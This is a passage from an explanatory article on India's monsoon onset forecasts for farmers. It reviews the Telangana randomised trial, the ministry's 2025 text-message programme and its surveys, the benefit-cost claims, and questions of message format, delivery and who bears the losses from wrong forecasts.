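Burlig and colleagues ran their trial in 250 villages in two districts of Telangana, excluding heavily irrigated ones. They randomly chose 100 villages to receive an onset forecast and 50 to receive an offer of insurance against a late monsoon. The other 100 received neither. J-PAL's *The Impact of Long-Range Weather Forecasts for Farmers’ in India* lists 497 households in the forecast group, 248 in the insurance group and 495 in the group that received neither.

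The forecast came from the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research, which used a statistical method rather than an AI weather model. It was available about 40 days before the expected onset. Survey staff explained it to farmers in person, in partnership with ICRISAT, a crop research institute well known in the area. They said the method had been within a week of the actual onset in 37 of the past 50 years. For 2022, it correctly predicted that the monsoon would start between 11 and 19 June, pause until 29 June and then continue.

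Before sharing the forecast, the staff asked each farmer to spread ten beans over a calendar of roughly two-week periods to show when they thought the monsoon would come. They repeated the exercise in June. By then, farmers in the comparison villages were wrong by about ten days on average, and those in the forecast villages by about seven. Farmers who received the forecast had moved their expectations towards it without fully adopting it.

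The forecast was for an average year, which was bad news for farmers who had expected an early monsoon and good news for those who had expected a late one. Burlig and colleagues divided the farmers into three equal groups by their original expectations, and compared each with similar farmers who had no forecast:

| | Expected an early monsoon | Expected an average monsoon | Expected a late monsoon |
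|---|---|---|---|
| Land cultivated | 22% less | No clear change | 21% more |
| Share growing a cash crop | No clear change | No clear change | 17 points higher |
| Spending on seed, fertiliser, labour and other inputs | No clear change | No clear change | 31% higher |

The increase in land among farmers who received good news was of borderline statistical significance. The evidence is stronger on a combined measure of farm investment, where a difference as large as the one between the good-news and bad-news groups would arise by chance less than one time in 1,000. The average change across all farmers was close to zero because the two groups changed in opposite directions.

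#### Did the farmers end up better off?

Farmers who received good news from the forecast invested more but did not clearly earn more from farming. July floods probably explain part of this, since more than half of the farmers reported flood losses. Among farmers without flood losses, those who received good news produced 57 per cent more than similar farmers without a forecast. Their profits were about $500 higher, but that estimate is too uncertain to rule out no gain. Burlig and colleagues had not planned this comparison in advance.

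Farmers who received bad news earned about $400 less from their farms, again with a wide margin of error. Their response to the forecast could still have been sensible if they put their money and time to better use elsewhere. An earlier version of the paper, *Long-Range Forecasts as Climate Adaptation* (Burlig, Jina and colleagues, 2024), reported that these farmers' outstanding debt fell by half but their mental health worsened.

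Across all households offered a forecast, food consumption per person was 7 per cent higher than in the comparison villages. A broader index of welfare, which included savings and assets, rose by 0.06 standard deviations, a small improvement that was only just statistically significant.

The trial is good evidence that onset forecasts influence farmers' decisions, but its conditions were more favourable than those of the IMD's service. Farmers had about 40 days' notice, compared with at most 28 from the IMD, and someone they had reason to trust explained the forecast in person. The forecast was also right that year. Based on its record, it would be wrong by more than a week about one year in four, and the trial, which covered only one year, couldn't measure what farmers lose when that happens.

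Jina also helped plan the forecasting system behind the ministry's 2025 programme, so the trial is not fully independent evidence for it. The team did register its analysis in advance. It later divided farmers into three groups instead of two, but disclosed this and found similar results with other groupings.

### What farmers said after the 2025 programme

The ministry's own evidence comes from phone surveys in Madhya Pradesh and Bihar by staff at the government's farm advice call centres. Between 31 and 52 per cent of farmers said they had adjusted their planting decisions, including when to sow, how to prepare the land and which crops and inputs to use, according to Agri Times.

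Precision Development's *Monsoon Onset Forecast Dissemination to Farmers in India–Kharif 2025*, an entry in its register of experiments, appears to describe the same surveys. The organisers randomly selected 4,050 farmers in Bihar and 7,275 in Madhya Pradesh from areas where the ministry had sent text messages. The entry does not give the number who answered. If farmers who remembered the message were more likely to take part, the results would overstate the message's influence.

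The range of 31 to 52 per cent is also hard to interpret. It could reflect differences between the two states, survey rounds or questions. It is unclear whether the percentages refer to everyone interviewed or only to those who remembered the forecast. If half of the farmers remembered it and 40 per cent of those changed their plans, for example, only 20 per cent of all farmers would have changed their plans.

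More seriously, the surveys had no control group. The monsoon stalled for almost three weeks in 2025, and many farmers would have delayed sowing anyway because they saw no rain. Some may also have given the answer they thought the government call centre's staff wanted. The surveys suggest that many farmers received the forecast and considered it relevant to their work, but they can't show how many changed their plans because of it or whether the changes helped.

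An experiment in Odisha could answer part of this question. Precision Development and its partners randomly chose 57 blocks to receive recorded voice calls as well as the ministry's text messages, while 61 blocks received only the texts. They selected 2,058 farmers for interviews. According to the AEA RCT Registry's *Experimental study of Monsoon Onset Forecast Dissemination (Round 1)*, the main outcomes include planting dates, crop choice and crop damage. Because both groups received the texts, the experiment measures the benefit of adding a call, not of the forecast itself. Precision Development lists the study as completed but gives no results.

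### Where the figure of $100 per dollar comes from

Michael Kremer, a Nobel Prize-winning economist at the University of Chicago, said in September 2025 that sending out AI weather forecasts was "likely generating more than $100 for farmers" for each dollar the government invested. Kremer helped develop the forecasting system and co-founded Precision Development, which designed the messages.

The nearest published basis for the claim is the Innovation Commission's *Harnessing Artificial Intelligence to Empower Farmers with Weather Information* (2025). The commission promotes agricultural innovations, and its secretariat is at the University of Chicago lab that worked on the 2025 programme. The commission puts the programme's total cost at about $0.027 per farmer, or roughly $1 million for 38 million farmers, including forecasts, message tests and delivery. It also cites four randomised trials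 of weather services in which farmers gained between $5 and $141 each.

Dividing those gains by the cost gives enormous ratios:

| Average gain per farmer | Benefit per dollar spent |
|---|---|
| $0.50 | $19 |
| $2.70 | $100 |
| $5 | $185 |
| $141 | $5,200 |

So the claim holds if the forecast was worth an average of $2.70 to each farmer who was sent it. That is plausible, but none of the four trials tested an onset forecast. The trials in Pakistan and Benin tested short-range forecasts, the one in Colombia combined weather with crop prices, and the one in Odisha provided farming advice by phone. The commission also cites the Telangana trial, which tested an onset forecast but found no clear average gain in farm profits. The commission does not calculate the benefits of the 2025 programme.

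Because each message costs so little, the benefit-cost ratio depends almost entirely on the average gain, which could be negative. If a wrong forecast caused one farmer in 50 to lose $150 in seed and labour, the average loss would be $3 per farmer, more than enough to cancel a gain of $2.70 per farmer.

An earlier draft paper, the Innovation Commission's *Improved Weather and Seasonal Forecasts* (2023), puts the benefits of better onset forecasts in India at $3 billion and the cost at $5.6 million over five years, a ratio of more than 500 to one. But it derives the $3 billion from a study of forecasts of total seasonal rainfall, not onset, and the cost covers buying the forecasts but not delivering them.

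The same draft reports a more direct, though preliminary, estimate of what an onset forecast is worth. Farmers in Telangana valued access to the forecast at $1.22 on average, about 45 times what the 2025 programme cost per farmer. They may have offered less than it was worth to them because they could hope to hear it free from a neighbour. A high return is therefore likely if the forecasts are accurate, but the $100 figure is extrapolated from other services.

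### Probabilities or advice?

Aitken and colleagues argue that forecasters should send farmers probabilities and let them decide. A forecaster doesn't know which farmers have savings, a well, drought-tolerant seed or a relative with a salary. In the example of the two neighbours, each can weigh the 30 per cent risk against their own circumstances, but being told only to wait costs the farmer with savings an average of 3,000 rupees.

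The argument is based on a theorem by the statistician David Blackwell. Someone who has the full probabilities can always reduce them to a yes or no, so they can do at least as well as someone who receives only the yes or no. This assumes that the probabilities are well calibrated and that the person understands them.

A farmer who misreads the probabilities may do worse. If the neighbour without savings treats a 30 per cent risk as no risk and sows, the mistake costs 6,600 rupees on average compared with waiting, so a simple instruction to wait would have been better. Whether probabilities help farmers as a group depends on how many misread them and how much those mistakes cost, which only tests with farmers can show.

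The 2025 team tested its messages in focus groups and in A/B tests, in which different groups of farmers receive different versions of a message. Farmers in the focus groups found percentages easier to understand alongside a ratio out of 100, according to the Innovation Commission. The Odisha experiment measures how well farmers understood probabilities, which should show whether the messages were clear enough.

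The team also had to leave out some information that its own theory recommends including. Its texts normally named only the two most likely consecutive weeks. Suppose two forecasts each give a combined 65 per cent chance of onset in weeks two and three, but the first gives a 10 per cent chance of a later onset and the second gives 35 per cent. The texts would have named the same weeks for both, although a farmer with little money should worry much more about the second forecast.

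Farmers in the Telangana trial received a range of dates and a record of past accuracy, rather than a probability for each week, so the trial's results can't show which format works better.

#### Farmers who take a forecast at face value

Some farmers combine a forecast with what they already know. Others replace their own expectations with it, perhaps because they assume the experts have considered everything. Aitken and colleagues show that even a mediocre forecast is safe for farmers who combine it with their own knowledge, because they can give it little weight. Farmers who replace their expectations benefit reliably only if the forecast is well calibrated and already includes what they know.

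This is why the team required its blended model to beat the evolving-expectations model. This requirement protects farmers who know the general history of the area, but not those with better local knowledge. A farmer whose village usually gets rain a week after the surrounding district could lose by trusting a forecast for a box 200 km across.

Forecasters could combine probabilities with conditional advice. A message could give the chance of a false onset and suggest that farmers who can't afford to sow twice wait until that chance falls below a certain level. Some evidence suggests that advice adds value. In the Odisha trial cited by the Innovation Commission, phone advice that included weather information raised profits by $4.50–13 per farmer on average, and by $30–47 in areas that had too much rain.

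### Judging a forecast by what farmers change

Aitken and colleagues also argue that researchers should judge a forecast by whether farmers change their decisions, not by one season's yields or profits. Suppose a forecast correctly gives an 80 per cent chance of a flood, and farmers pay for precautions. If the flood doesn't come, a trial that year will record the cost of the precautions and none of the benefit. Adding more farmers to the trial doesn't help, because they all had the same weather. Researchers would have to combine results from many years and regions.

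A good forecast can lower a farmer's average income. In an example from Aitken and colleagues, a farmer earns 100 in a normal year and nothing in a drought, which has a 10 per cent chance of happening. With insurance, the farmer would earn 81 in a normal year and 16 in a drought. Without a forecast, the insurance isn't worth buying, so the farmer goes uninsured and earns 90 on average.

Now suppose a forecast gives a warning in one year out of five, and drought follows half of the warnings and never occurs without one. A farmer who buys insurance only after a warning has an average income of 89.7, slightly less than before, but never ends up with nothing. If the farmer's well-being grows with the square root of income, its average rises from 9 to 9.3. Researchers who measured only income in a trial would wrongly conclude that the forecast did harm.

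This is a convincing case against relying on one harvest, and the July floods in Telangana illustrate it. But a changed decision is a sign of benefit only if the forecast is sound and the farmer has understood it. If changed decisions are the measure, a farmer who mistakes a 65 per cent chance for a certainty and sows too early also counts as a success.

Researchers therefore need to check the forecast's accuracy and farmers' understanding of it, as well as farmers' decisions. They also need a control group to show that the forecast caused any change in those decisions. The ministry's surveys covered decisions, in line with the theory, but could not show what caused them.

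### Reaching farmers in 2026

The agriculture ministry planned to distribute the IMD's block forecasts partly through Agri Stack, its system for farm records. The ministry already has a register of more than 100 million farmers' phone numbers, according to the Innovation Commission. The best-documented service in 2026 is in Telangana and sends forecasts by WhatsApp.

A text message works on a basic phone but has little room for a forecast's probabilities. An app or a WhatsApp message can show all four weeks and explain what they mean, but the farmer needs a smartphone and a data connection. Recorded calls reach people who can't read, and they can be cheap. A broader voice advice service in Odisha cost less than $0.20 per farmer a year once it had five million users. Radio is also cheap, but a station that serves hundreds of blocks can't easily read out a forecast for each.

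Sending farmers more messages may not help. The Innovation Commission reviewed six randomised trials, and only one, in Maharashtra, found no change in behaviour. Farmers in that trial received up to 100 texts a month with weather, prices and crop advice, so they may not have noticed the forecasts.

Some farmers may not receive the forecasts. The 2025 programme drew on lists such as that of PM-Kisan, a scheme that pays farmers who own land. Tenants and sharecroppers also lose money when a crop fails, but they may not be on such a list. A woman who farms land registered in her husband's name may see the forecast only if he passes it on. If Agri Stack relies on land records to identify farmers, it could have the same gaps.

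Farmers who don't receive a forecast may still hear about it from neighbours, but the evidence is mixed. In Pakistan, farmers who received no forecast still adjusted their work when many of their neighbours had one. In Telangana, Burlig and colleagues found no sign that the forecast changed the expectations of other farmers in the same village. But they had given it to only a few households in each village, so a forecast sent by mass text message might spread further.

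### Who pays when the forecast is wrong?

Farmers bear most of the loss from a wrong forecast. If all 38.8 million farmers in the 2025 programme had received a perfectly calibrated forecast with a 65 per cent chance of onset in the two named weeks, the rains would still have come outside those weeks for about 13.6 million of them in an average year. The number could be far higher in a bad year, because errors affect whole regions at once.

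Insurance could cover part of the loss, but few farmers in the Telangana trial had any, and fewer than 1 per cent had heard of rainfall insurance before the trial began. The policy that Burlig and colleagues offered paid up to about $190 if the monsoon was at least 15 days late. A false onset did not count as the monsoon's arrival, so a farmer who lost seedlings to one could still receive a payment, but only if the real onset came late enough.

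Arun Shanker, a plant scientist at the government's dryland farming institute in Hyderabad, called the scale of the 2025 programme impressive in *India’s AI monsoon predictions inspire investment*, an article on the science news site SciDev.Net. But he said forecasts should also cover soil moisture, heat stress and how sensitive the crop is at each stage of growth. Soil moisture forecasts would help a farmer whose soil is still too dry for sowing after the first rains, but including all three additions would make the messages to farmers longer and add more forecasts that could be wrong.

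Officials have defended the programme mainly by pointing to farmers' responses. Choudhary, the junior agriculture minister, cited the survey results in his March 2026 reply to parliament. The Indian models he promised to add could reduce the number of wrong forecasts, but he did not say who should bear the losses from those that remain.

Farmers will also judge the forecasts for themselves. According to the Innovation Commission, earlier research found that farmers invested more in planting in response to favourable forecasts of seasonal rainfall in the parts of India where those forecasts were more accurate. To judge the IMD's onset forecasts, farmers need to know how often those forecasts have been right in their area. The staff in Telangana gave farmers that information in a single sentence, and the IMD could do the same once it has published its own record of accuracy.
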